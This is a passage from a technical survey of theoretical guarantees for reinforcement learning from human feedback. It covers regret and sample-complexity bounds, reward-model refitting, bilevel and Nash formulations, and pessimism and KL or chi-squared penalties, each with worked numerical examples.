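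Their algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the possible rewards and another over the environment's dynamics, meaning the chances of moving from each state to the next. In each round it draws two guesses from these distributions, computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies and updates the distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of drawing the best policy tends to 1, and the expected regret over T steps has the asymptotic rate

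S·√(2·A·T·log A),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 5 actions this is about 40√T, or an average loss of 0.04 per step over a million steps. But the theorem does not establish that the rate applies by then. The proof compares the squared regret in each round with the information gained about the best policy, and it bounds their ratio only in the limit, once the learned dynamics have converged. Novoseller and colleagues left finite-time guarantees to future work.

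The dynamics of text generation are known, since each new token is appended to the text. According to Novoseller and colleagues, known dynamics would give a finite-time version of their result in a simpler setting, where one of the two policies is drawn from a fixed distribution. In the full algorithm, both policies change during learning, and the proof also handles this change asymptotically.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, then gave explicit bounds. They assume a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever policy π has a higher value than π′ from a state s,

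P(a trajectory of π beats one of π′) − 1/2 ≥ C₀·(v_π(s) − v_π′(s)).

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state it compares the available actions, each followed by the policy already chosen for the later steps, until it finds one that is nearly best. Suppose also that preferences between policies are strongly transitive: if π₁ is better than π₂ and π₂ is better than π₃, then π₁ beats π₃ by at least as large a margin as in either of the other two comparisons. The algorithm then finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of comparisons of order

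H²·S·A·log(S/δ)/ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Any method needs at least the order of S·A/ε², so the bound exceeds the minimum by a factor of about H², apart from logarithms.

With H = 5, S = 20, A = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 900,000 comparisons, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. For a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a separate state, so S is enormous even for short texts. The theorem is therefore useful only for much smaller problems.

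The assumption about C₀ is also substantial. Xu and colleagues show what can go wrong without it in an example with three policies and a person who always prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward.

| Policy | Total reward of a trajectory | Expected reward | Loses most often to |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | Q (80% of comparisons) |
| Q | always 0.02 | 0.020 | R (60%) |
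| R | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.300 | P (52%) |

R has the highest expected reward, but no policy beats both of the others. Collecting more comparisons would not help identify the policy with the highest expected reward, because this person would make the same choices if the reward of 0.5 were 0.03, and P would then have the highest expected reward.

Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model can violate the assumption too. Suppose one policy earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.5. The first has twice the expected reward, but its trajectories win only 44% of comparisons. An algorithm that counts wins would choose the wrong policy. Fitting a reward model avoids this mistake but introduces other difficulties.

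### A reward that changes with the policy

Many global guarantees in reinforcement learning depend on the performance difference lemma, which compares the values of two policies one decision at a time. For any policies π and π′,

v(π) − v(π′) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E_{s∼d_h}[Q_h(s, π) − V_h(s)].

Here d_h is the distribution of states that π reaches at step h, and V_h(s) is the expected reward from state s at step h onward under π′. Q_h(s, π) is that expected reward when π chooses the action at step h and π′ chooses the later ones.

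To derive the lemma, let u_k be the expected reward of a hybrid policy that follows π for the first k steps and π′ afterwards. Then u_0 = v(π′) and u_H = v(π), so v(π) − v(π′) is the sum of the increments u_h − u_{h−1}. The two hybrids in each increment both follow π before step h, so they reach the same states and collect the same rewards up to that point. Both follow π′ after step h, so only the choice at step h differs, and its effect is the term in square brackets.

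Xu and colleagues apply the lemma with the best policy as π and the learned policy as π′. Their algorithm limits the expected loss from each decision to ε/H, so the total loss over H steps is at most ε. Proofs for policy gradient methods use the lemma similarly. The gradient is built from the advantages of individual actions, and by the lemma, those advantages add up to the gap from the best policy.

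The derivation requires one fixed reward to score every hybrid, because otherwise the earlier rewards and the intermediate values would not cancel. The analysis of Xu and colleagues meets this requirement, since the hidden reward never changes and the algorithm never fits a substitute for it. In iterative RLHF, however, developers refit the reward model on responses from the current policy. Let r_π be the reward model fitted on the responses of π, and let F(π) = V(π; r_π) be the policy's score under it. For the current policy π_t and the policy π★ that maximises F,

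F(π★) − F(π_t) = [V(π★; r_t) − V(π_t; r_t)] + [V(π★; r_★) − V(π★; r_t)],

where r_t and r_★ are the reward models fitted on the responses of π_t and π★. The lemma applies to the first bracket, which uses a single reward model. The second bracket is the change in the score of π★ when developers refit the reward model on its responses, and the advantages under r_t give no information about it.

Suppose a policy gives response B with probability p and response A otherwise. The reward model always scores A at 0.5 but scores B at p, because the fitting procedure shrinks the scores of rarely seen responses towards zero. The policy's average score is then F(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p². At p = 0, the reward model scores B at 0, so switching to B appears to lower the policy's score by 0.5. But if the policy always gave B, the refitted model would score B at 1, and F would rise from 0.5 to 1.

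The gradient also has an extra term because the reward model changes with p. With the reward model held fixed, raising p changes the score at the rate p − 0.5. The change in the reward model adds p, so the full derivative is 2p − 0.5. At p = 0.4, the fixed-reward derivative is −0.1 and the full derivative is 0.3, so an ordinary policy gradient step lowers p even though F increases with p.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the extra part in general. If θ are the policy's parameters, φ are those of the reward model, J is the policy's objective and L is the loss used to fit the reward model, the full gradient (written as a row) is

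∇_θJ − (∇_φJ)ᵀ·[∇²_φφL]^(−1)·∇²_φθL.

Standard iterative RLHF uses only ∇_θJ. Gauthier and colleagues call the term it omits the parameter-steering term, because it measures how the policy's responses steer the reward model's future parameters. They argue that without this term, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, which then learns from the resulting responses and can reinforce those errors. They add a penalty that approximates the term, and report that it prevented this failure in controlled environments and when training the language model Llama-3.2-1B.

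A policy at which ∇_θJ is zero may therefore not be a stationary point of F, let alone its maximum. Including the missing term would give the correct gradient of F, but F is still a score from a fitted reward model, so a global guarantee for F would not by itself bound the loss in true reward.

If developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it, the second bracket disappears and the lemma applies again. But freezing it leaves the error discussed earlier, the gap between the best policy for the fitted reward and the best policy for the true one.

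### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, formulate RLHF as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. The outer problem chooses the reward model's parameters ν, and the inner problem trains a policy on that reward model:

maximise G(ν, θ★(ν)) over ν, where θ★(ν) maximises V(θ; r_ν) over θ.

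The outer objective measures how well the reward model predicts human choices between responses from the resulting policy:

G(ν, θ) = E_{π_θ}[log σ(r_ν(preferred) − r_ν(rejected))].

To improve ν by gradient steps, an algorithm has to know how the best policy changes with the reward model. The implicit gradient supplies this derivative in three steps:

1. At the inner optimum, ∇_θV(θ★(ν); r_ν) = 0.
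2. Differentiating with respect to ν gives ∇²_θθV·(dθ★/dν) + ∇²_θνV = 0.
3. Therefore dθ★/dν = −[∇²_θθV]^(−1)·∇²_θνV.

The inner problem must have an optimum that varies smoothly with ν, and its Hessian ∇²_θθV (the matrix of second derivatives) must be invertible. Policy training can violate both conditions.

Suppose response A has score 0, response B has score ν, and θ is the log-odds of giving B. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives A when ν is negative and always gives B when ν is positive. At ν = 0 every policy is optimal, and the best policy jumps from A to B, so it has no derivative there. When ν is not 0, no finite θ is optimal, because any finite θ gives the worse response some probability.

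With a KL penalty, the optimum is θ★ = θ_ref + ν/β, where θ_ref is the log-odds under the reference policy. Its derivative with respect to ν is 1/β, or 20 when β is 0.05, but small errors can still make the computed derivative inaccurate. The second derivative with respect to θ at the optimum is −β·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of B. If p is 10^(−6), the inverse of this second derivative has a magnitude of about 2 × 10^7. The computation multiplies that inverse by ∇²_θνV, so an error of 10^(−6) in ∇²_θνV would change the result by about 20, as much as the derivative itself.

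If each response has its own logit, adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. The inner objective is also not concave in θ, so training may stop at a stationary point other than θ★. The equation in step 1 holds there too, but the formula then describes how a poor policy changes with ν.

Chakraborty and colleagues rule these cases out by assuming that the inner objective satisfies the PL condition and has a unique optimum, and that all the Hessian's eigenvalues are at least a fixed distance from zero. At a maximum, the objective then curves downwards in every direction. They prove a finite-time guarantee, but only for a stationary point of the outer problem. Over T updates of the reward model, the average squared gradient of the outer objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

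Penalty methods avoid differentiating the best policy. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a charge for its suboptimality:

minimise f(ν, θ) + λ·[max_θ′ V(θ′; r_ν) − V(θ; r_ν)] over both ν and θ.

Here f is the outer loss, which is −G for RLHF, and λ is the penalty weight. The term in brackets is the policy's optimality gap under the current reward model, so it is zero exactly when θ is optimal for that model.

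How large λ must be depends on how small the policy's gap needs to be. Suppose f varies by at most C, and an algorithm finds a solution within ε of the minimum of the penalised problem. Any pair with an optimal policy has no penalty, so the solution's f plus its penalty can exceed that pair's f by at most ε. The solution's penalty is therefore at most C + ε. Since the penalty is λ times the policy's gap, the gap is at most (C + ε)/λ. With C = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 100, the gap is at most 0.011. Shen and colleagues also prove that the solution's outer loss is within ε of the lowest among all pairs whose policies have a gap no larger than the solution's own.

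The penalty still contains a maximum over policies, but the maximum value is easier to differentiate than the policy that attains it. In the two-response example without KL regularisation, the best value is max(0, ν), which has a corner at ν = 0. With regularisation it becomes β·log(1 − q + q·e^(ν/β)), where q is the reference probability of B. This function is smooth, and its derivative with respect to ν is the probability that the best policy gives B. The algorithm therefore needs a nearly optimal policy for the current reward model, but no second derivatives.

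The penalised problem can itself have poor stationary points, and the convergence theorem of Shen and colleagues bounds a form of its gradient. The penalty therefore fixes how the search direction is calculated, but it does not guarantee that following that direction leads to the global optimum.

When the inner problem optimises over complete responses with a KL penalty, its exact solution is the reweighted reference policy given earlier. Substituting this solution leaves a single optimisation problem, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). However, it applies only if the policy class contains the reweighted policy, and the resulting objective can still be non-concave in a network's parameters.

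Gauthier and colleagues reverse the two levels, putting the policy on the outer level and reward fitting on the inner one. They assume that the reward-fitting loss is strongly convex, which guarantees that the Hessian in their formula has an inverse. This assumption holds for the Bradley–Terry loss with a linear reward model and a squared penalty on its parameters, but generally not with a neural network.

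### Preferences that form a cycle

Both the lemma and the bilevel formulation assume that a reward can represent people's preferences. Suppose that equal numbers of people rank three responses as follows:

- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

Even if each person ranks responses A, B and C consistently, two thirds of people can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To match these majorities, a Bradley–Terry reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for each comparison, however many people take part.

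The usual proof now fails at its first line. The suboptimality gap is J★ − J(π), and J requires a reward. Theorists therefore define success by a game between two policies. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, use the objective

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β·KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. One player chooses π₁ to raise J and the other chooses π₂ to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players use the same policy at the equilibrium and J is 1/2. The gap of a policy π becomes

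1/2 − min_π₂ J(π, π₂),

which is the most that any opponent can gain against it.

In the three-response example without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives A has a gap of 1/6, since an opponent that always gives C wins two thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response with probability 1/3 has a gap of zero, because every opponent wins half the time. Since no single response is best, a global guarantee in this setting means that no other policy beats the learned one by more than ε, after accounting for the penalties.

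Xu and colleagues mentioned such a solution but set it aside because finding it usually involves an exponential number of policies. Ye and colleagues instead assume that a computer can find the exact equilibrium for any given preference function. They also assume a finite set of N candidate preference functions that contains the true one. Their algorithm keeps the candidates that agree closely with the best fit to the data, and chooses the policy that performs best under the least favourable of these. From n independent comparisons collected in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, its gap is at most

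4·√(2·C·log(N/δ)/n).

The coverage coefficient C depends on how well the data represent contests between the equilibrium policy and every possible opponent. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, a gap of 0.1 requires about 54,000 comparisons, or 5.4 million if C is 100. Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models, because different models give very different responses. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models.

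They also trained preference models that take both responses as input, and compared them with Bradley–Terry reward models built from the same base models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the preference model was 94.8% accurate on reasoning comparisons, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry model, while their accuracy on ordinary chat was about the same. This supports using a more flexible model, but it isn't direct evidence of cyclic preferences, since errors may be easier to detect when two answers are processed together.

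Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a narrower class of preferences that still allows cycles. Each response has a known list of d numerical features φ, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = μ(φ₁ᵀ·Θ·φ₂),

where μ can be the sigmoid. The unknown matrix Θ satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ, so that swapping the responses reverses the preference. The cycle above fits this model exactly: place the three responses at equal distances around a circle and set the off-diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix Θ to 0.8 and −0.8.

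Suppose an algorithm estimates Θ and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game. Let e² be the average squared length of the estimation error applied to the features of the chosen responses. For the sigmoid and a KL penalty, the theorem of Lee and colleagues gives a gap of at most

¼·(1/(2β) + 1)·e².

With β = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0003. The bound without regularisation is proportional to e rather than e² for small errors, and is about 0.0025 here.

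The improvement comes from two facts. A policy always ties with itself, whatever the estimate of Θ, so the estimation error e matters only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the chosen policy. Regularisation limits this difference to the order of the square root of the gap. Apart from a smaller term, the gap is therefore at most a constant times e·√gap, and so at most a constant times e². The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, whereas earlier proofs of such fast rates depended on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

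If the algorithm collects comparisons as it learns, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

min{d⁴·(log T)²/(β·c), d²·√(T/c)},

apart from further logarithmic factors. The constant c measures how well the available responses cover the different directions of the feature space, and the theorem requires it to be positive. Even with d = 100 and c = 1, and ignoring the hidden constants, the second bound gives an average gap below 1 only after 100 million rounds.

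These theorems are about how many comparisons an algorithm needs, and they assume that it can solve each estimated game exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a more practical method, which updates the policy along the gradient of its regularised chance of winning. The comparisons can come from a learned preference model or directly from people. Using people avoids errors in the learned model, but the method still has to train a neural policy.

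### Training without a reward model

The algorithm in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not use a reward model. At each step, it changes the policy's d parameters slightly in a random direction and draws N pairs of trajectories, each with one trajectory from the original policy and one from the altered policy. It then collects M human judgements of each pair, converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in reward, and uses the average difference to estimate the gradient.

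The true reward is fixed and there is no inner problem to solve. The algorithm also assumes that preferences follow from reward differences in a known way, which excludes cycles between trajectories. Even so, the guarantee is only for convergence to a stationary policy, with an error after T steps of order

H·d/T + d²·√(log M)/√M + H·d^(3/2)/√N.

The bound is polynomial but can be very large. With 100 parameters, and ignoring constants, the middle term falls below 1 only after about two billion judgements of each pair.

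In this case, the policy is the obstacle to a global guarantee. The value of a neural policy is generally not concave in the policy's parameters, and its gradient can be small far from the optimum. Replacing people with an exact automatic checker would remove cyclic preferences and the need to refit a reward model, but the non-concavity, the small gradients and the slow training of softmax policies would remain.

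Human feedback creates difficulties that would remain even with a simpler policy. If the policy were just a table of response probabilities, its KL-regularised objective would be concave for any fixed reward. But refitting the reward model on the policy's own responses would still change that objective during training, and a majority could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The bilevel problem combines difficulties from the feedback and the policy. It is nested because the reward is learned from feedback on the policy's responses, and its inner problem is hard to solve and differentiate because the policy objective is non-concave and has a singular Hessian.

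## How many human comparisons are enough?

Theorems about how many human comparisons are enough usually assume that a computer carries out every other step perfectly. It finds the best-fitting reward model among all the candidates and then the best policy for that reward model, however hard those searches are. The only error left comes from the limited number of human judgements. Whether gradient training can find these exact solutions is a separate question. Most of the theorems also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

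No single number of comparisons is enough for every problem. The number needed depends on which responses people compared and how far apart the rewards are. It also depends on the target, because finding the policy with the best KL-regularised value can take far fewer comparisons than finding the one with the highest reward.

### Coverage

In the offline setting, developers collect all the comparisons before training, and both responses in each pair usually come from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well such data cover a policy π by the coefficient

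C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where the average is over prompts and over responses from π. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If π always gives the same response to a prompt, C(π) is 1 divided by the reference probability of that response.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.9, B with probability just under 0.1, and C with probability one in a million. A policy that always gives B has a coefficient of about 10, and one that always gives C has a coefficient of a million. If developers collect 100,000 comparisons, which contain 200,000 responses, there is an 82% chance that C never appears.

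Suppose the human comparisons never include response C, and responses A and B have rewards of 0 and 1. C could then have a reward of 2, which would make it the best response, or a reward of 0, and the data would fit both equally well. An algorithm has to choose the same policy in both cases. If that policy gives C with probability q, its expected reward is at least 1 − q below the best possible when C's reward is 2, and at least q below it when C's reward is 0. The loss is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the two cases, and more comparisons of A and B cannot lower this bound.

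A realistic offline guarantee therefore compares the learned policy with the best policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to that policy's coefficient in a single-policy guarantee, and to the largest coefficient of any policy in the class in an all-policy guarantee. For competing with the policy that always gives B, these coefficients are 10 and a million, respectively.

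### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

Data can sometimes identify the best response without containing it, because comparisons of similar responses also provide information about it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. In their example with four responses, each unit of the first feature lowers the reward by 1, and each unit of the second raises it by 0.1.

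| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

D is the best response, but it never appears in the data. Its reward depends only on the weight of the second feature. Comparing A and B many times reveals that weight, because they differ only in that feature.

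The usual method, maximum likelihood, can still go wrong because only one comparison gives information about the first feature. B is worse than C but wins that comparison with probability 27%. When B wins, the most likely reward model gives the first feature a positive weight, so A and B both score higher than D. A policy that chooses the highest-scoring option then loses at least 1. For large n, the average loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many more times people compare A with B. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1.

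Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward. Let V(π) be the expected true reward of a policy, without a KL penalty. The algorithm computes a lower estimate L(π) by subtracting a margin that grows with the uncertainty about π, so that L(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy with probability at least 1 − δ. It then chooses the policy π̂ with the highest L. For the best policy π★,

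V(π★) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π★) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π★) − L(π★).

The first inequality holds because L(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because π̂ maximises L. The loss therefore depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. Without the lower estimate, the algorithm could choose any policy whose reward it overestimated, so a guarantee would require good coverage of all such policies.

In the four-response example with n = 10,000, the margin for B is about 100 times the margin for D. As n grows, the margin for D shrinks like 1/√n, while the margin for B stays about the same, since B's reward still rests on one comparison. In general, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most

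c·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²·n))·‖Σ^(−1/2)·(φ★ − v)‖.

Here c is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward differences that the model allows. The last factor measures feature coverage. In it, φ★ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, v is a fixed baseline such as the features of C, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the features of two compared responses. The formula assumes that Σ has an inverse, and a small correction handles other cases.

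Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the coverage factor can be as large as Λ, every method has a loss of at least the order of Λ·√(d/n) on some problem, provided n is large enough. Pessimism therefore achieves the best possible dependence on d and n. But these results assume fixed features. For a reward model that is nonlinear in its parameters, their bound on the estimation error includes a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

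Zhu and colleagues' results also cover rankings of K responses, like those that contractors produced for InstructGPT. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. The bound for this method counts n independent rankings rather than pairs, so it holds even when pairs from the same ranking are correlated. Another method fits the probability of the whole ranking at once. It has the smaller variance as the number of rankings tends to infinity, but its finite-sample bound requires K⁴ times as many rankings (6,561 times as many for K = 9), with other factors held equal. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger bound to a loose proof. A developer who compared only the finite-sample bounds would probably choose the pairwise method, which is asymptotically less efficient.

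### KL and chi-squared penalties

The pessimistic margin is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, like the KL penalty in InstructGPT, can serve a similar purpose. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this and so cannot reliably prevent over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

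Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 1 higher than every other response, although it is no better. This could happen if the response appeared in the data once and won its comparison. With β = 0.05, the best KL-regularised policy multiplies the odds of this response by e^20, or about 485 million, and so gives it with probability 0.998. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from the reference policy. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.69, which is less than the false reward advantage of 1.

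The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (C(π) − 1)/2, grows much faster than the KL divergence and is about 500,000 for a policy that always gives the overrated response. If it replaces the KL divergence in the penalty, with the same β, the best policy gives that response with probability 0.000021. In general, if the rewards span a range R_max, a KL penalty can let a response's probability grow by a factor of exp(R_max/β), while a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R_max/β.

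The chi-squared penalty works as a form of pessimism because it controls how much an error in the reward model matters to a new policy. Let e² be the average squared error of the reward model r̂ on responses from the reference policy, after adding whatever constant brings its scores for each prompt closest to the true rewards. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|r̂ − r|] ≤ e·√C(π).

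An error of 0.01 on the reference policy's responses can therefore become at most about 0.03 for a policy with C = 10, but the limit is 10 for a policy with C = 1,000,000. The argument then takes three steps:

1. For any β > 0, e·√C(π) ≤ β·C(π)/2 + e²/(2β).
2. Subtracting β·C(π)/2 from the estimated reward therefore gives a lower estimate of the true reward, apart from the constant e²/(2β), which is the same for every policy.
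3. If π̂ has the highest penalised score, its true reward is at most β·C(π) + e²/β below that of any other policy π. With β = e/√C(π), this is 2e·√C(π).

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into DPO, which needs no separate reward model. If z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO treats β·log z as the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt. Their algorithm, χPO, uses β·(z + log z) instead and clips large differences in this reward between two responses. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log z term comes from a KL penalty, which they keep so that every response has a positive probability and the formula remains valid.

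They prove that, for a class of policies derived from N candidate reward functions that include the true one, a suitable β keeps the loss in true reward relative to any policy π within a constant multiple of

R_max·exp(2·R_max)·√(C(π)·log(N/δ)/n).

This is a single-policy guarantee, and the learned policy's loss contains no penalty term. The best β depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which developers do not know. If they choose β without knowing it, the bound contains C(π) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues also describe a problem on which, for every β, DPO either over-optimises or stays too close to the reference policy, while χPO can be tuned to avoid both.

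Ignoring the constant, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 920,000 comparisons when R_max = 1, C = 10, δ = 0.05 and there are a million candidate reward functions. Raising R_max to 5 increases the number of comparisons needed to about 200 trillion.

### Large reward differences

The exponential factor comes from the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model. A comparison is informative about a reward difference t only to the extent that changing t changes the probability of winning. The sigmoid's slope, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), measures this sensitivity and shrinks roughly like e^(−t) when t is large. The table shows how many comparisons of the same pair are needed to estimate t with a standard error of 0.1, which is approximately 100 divided by the slope.

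| Reward difference | Probability that the better response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 2,214 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

Raising the difference in reward from 0 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 5,500. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the square of the smallest slope, so the same change multiplies its sample size by about 30 million. Worst-case analysis therefore accounts for part of the exponential factor in such theorems, but the table shows that a large part reflects a real need for more comparisons when people compare responses of very different quality.

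Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an online algorithm can avoid it by choosing which responses people compare next. They criticise methods that pair each new response with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's response has reward 0, the current policy's has reward 10, and the best response has reward 11. Against the reference response, the current one loses about 4.5 times in 100,000 comparisons and the best one about 1.7 times, so it is hard to tell them apart. Compared directly, the best response beats the current one 73% of the time, so a hundred comparisons would almost always identify it.

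The SE-POPO algorithm works in intervals. Within each interval, it keeps updating the policy that supplies the first response in every pair, while a fixed policy called the sampler supplies the second. The policy learned in one interval becomes the sampler for the next, so the sampler improves along with the policy. To encourage unfamiliar responses, SE-POPO favours reward models under which the new policy would often beat the sampler, whereas earlier methods favour those under which the best policy would earn a high reward. SE-POPO's exploration bonus is therefore a probability, so it cannot exceed 1 before weighting, however large the rewards are.

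The proof has to convert a small loss in winning probability back into a small loss in reward. Let y★ be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the sampler's response. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by no more than 1, then

r(y★) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y★ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

There is no exponential factor because the two probabilities cannot lie on the same flat end of the sigmoid. The best response is at least as good as y′, so it beats y′ at least half the time. If y is better than y′ by at most 1, it beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y is better by more than 1, the inequality may fail, but the policy has then improved substantially on the sampler, and the total range of rewards limits how often this can happen.

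The resulting number of comparisons is polynomial in R_max, which answers a question earlier researchers had left open. The result does not improve what an algorithm can learn from a fixed data set in which almost every comparison is lopsided. Like the theorems for offline data, it also assumes that the algorithm exactly solves each fitting problem, which now includes the bonus.

### Faster rates with KL regularisation

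The guarantees so far concern the true reward without a penalty. Their error shrinks like 1/√n, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. If the goal is instead to maximise the KL-regularised objective J, on the order of 1/(ε·β) comparisons can be enough.

The improvement comes from how a reward error changes the policy. Without regularisation, a small error can reverse the order of two responses and make the policy switch completely to the worse one. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the loss is 0.1, about as large as the error that caused it. With regularisation, the policy's probabilities change gradually:

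1. If the reward model's error is e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y), the learned policy π̂ is proportional to π★·exp(e/β).
2. As with any policy, its gap in J is β·KL(π̂ ‖ π★).
3. When e is small compared with β, this KL divergence is about Var(e)/(2β²), where the variance is over responses from π★. The gap is therefore about Var(e)/(2β).

In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, underestimating the reward of the better response by 0.1 produces a gap of 0.0024. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the gap to 0.0006, a quarter as large. J is flat near its maximum, so a small change in the policy lowers J very little.

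The typical squared error falls as 1/n, so the gap falls as 1/(β·n). For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 1/ε² gives 10,000 comparisons and 1/(ε·β) gives 1,000, both up to constants. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues applies to the unregularised reward, so it does not conflict with this result.

In their work on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues prove a version of the third step that holds for errors of any size, bounding the gap by E[e²]/β, with the expectation taken over responses from an intermediate policy. They show that the faster rate requires neither pessimism nor an exploration bonus. Their offline algorithm fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and uses the best policy for that model. In each round, the online version pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, obtains a judgement, and refits the model. Their regret bound is logarithmic because the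 gap depends on the squared error. If the squared error after t rounds is of order 1/t, the gaps over T rounds add up to order log T, whereas the unsquared errors, of order 1/√t, would add up to order √T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

Greedy sampling works here because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. For rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each response a probability between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability. The policy therefore never stops trying any response that the reference policy can give, and data from the reference policy cover every candidate to some extent. This upper limit is the same one that Huang and colleagues consider too weak. It is enough to prove a rate in n, but it can be enormous, and it enters the theorem as a constant. For the Bradley–Terry model, the offline theorem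 of Wu and colleagues guarantees an ε-optimal policy from

n ≥ 6·(1/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·C₀·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. If the data come from that policy, C₀ is 1. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 200,000 comparisons for β = 1 but about 130 trillion for β = 0.1. The figure of 1,000 leaves out a factor of 1.3 billion from the exponential alone. Wu and colleagues say that whether this factor is necessary deserves further study.

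They also tested the online method in simulations with six possible responses, five-dimensional features and β = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than methods with an exploration bonus, but its regret grew at about the same rate. These simulations support the dependence on T, but at β = 1 they provide little evidence about a constant that grows exponentially in 1/β.

The online method pairs new responses with the reference policy's responses, the practice that Chen and colleagues criticise. This does little harm when rewards are between 0 and 1, because even the best response wins at most 73% of comparisons. It would do more harm if rewards had a wider range.

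### Matching upper and lower bounds

An upper bound shows that some number of samples is enough, but a better algorithm or proof might need fewer. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves matching upper and lower bounds for a problem with a finite table of K state–action pairs. Apart from logarithmic factors, and for sufficiently small ε, the number of samples that an algorithm needs is of order

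K·H³/(ε·max{ε, β}),

where H is the effective horizon. For ε smaller than β, this is the fast rate, K·H³/(ε·β), and for ε larger than β it is the usual K·H³/ε². The best earlier bounds with the fast rate contained H⁵ instead of H³. For one-step problems, which are closer to the usual model of alignment, Liu credits earlier researchers with matching bounds in both regimes.

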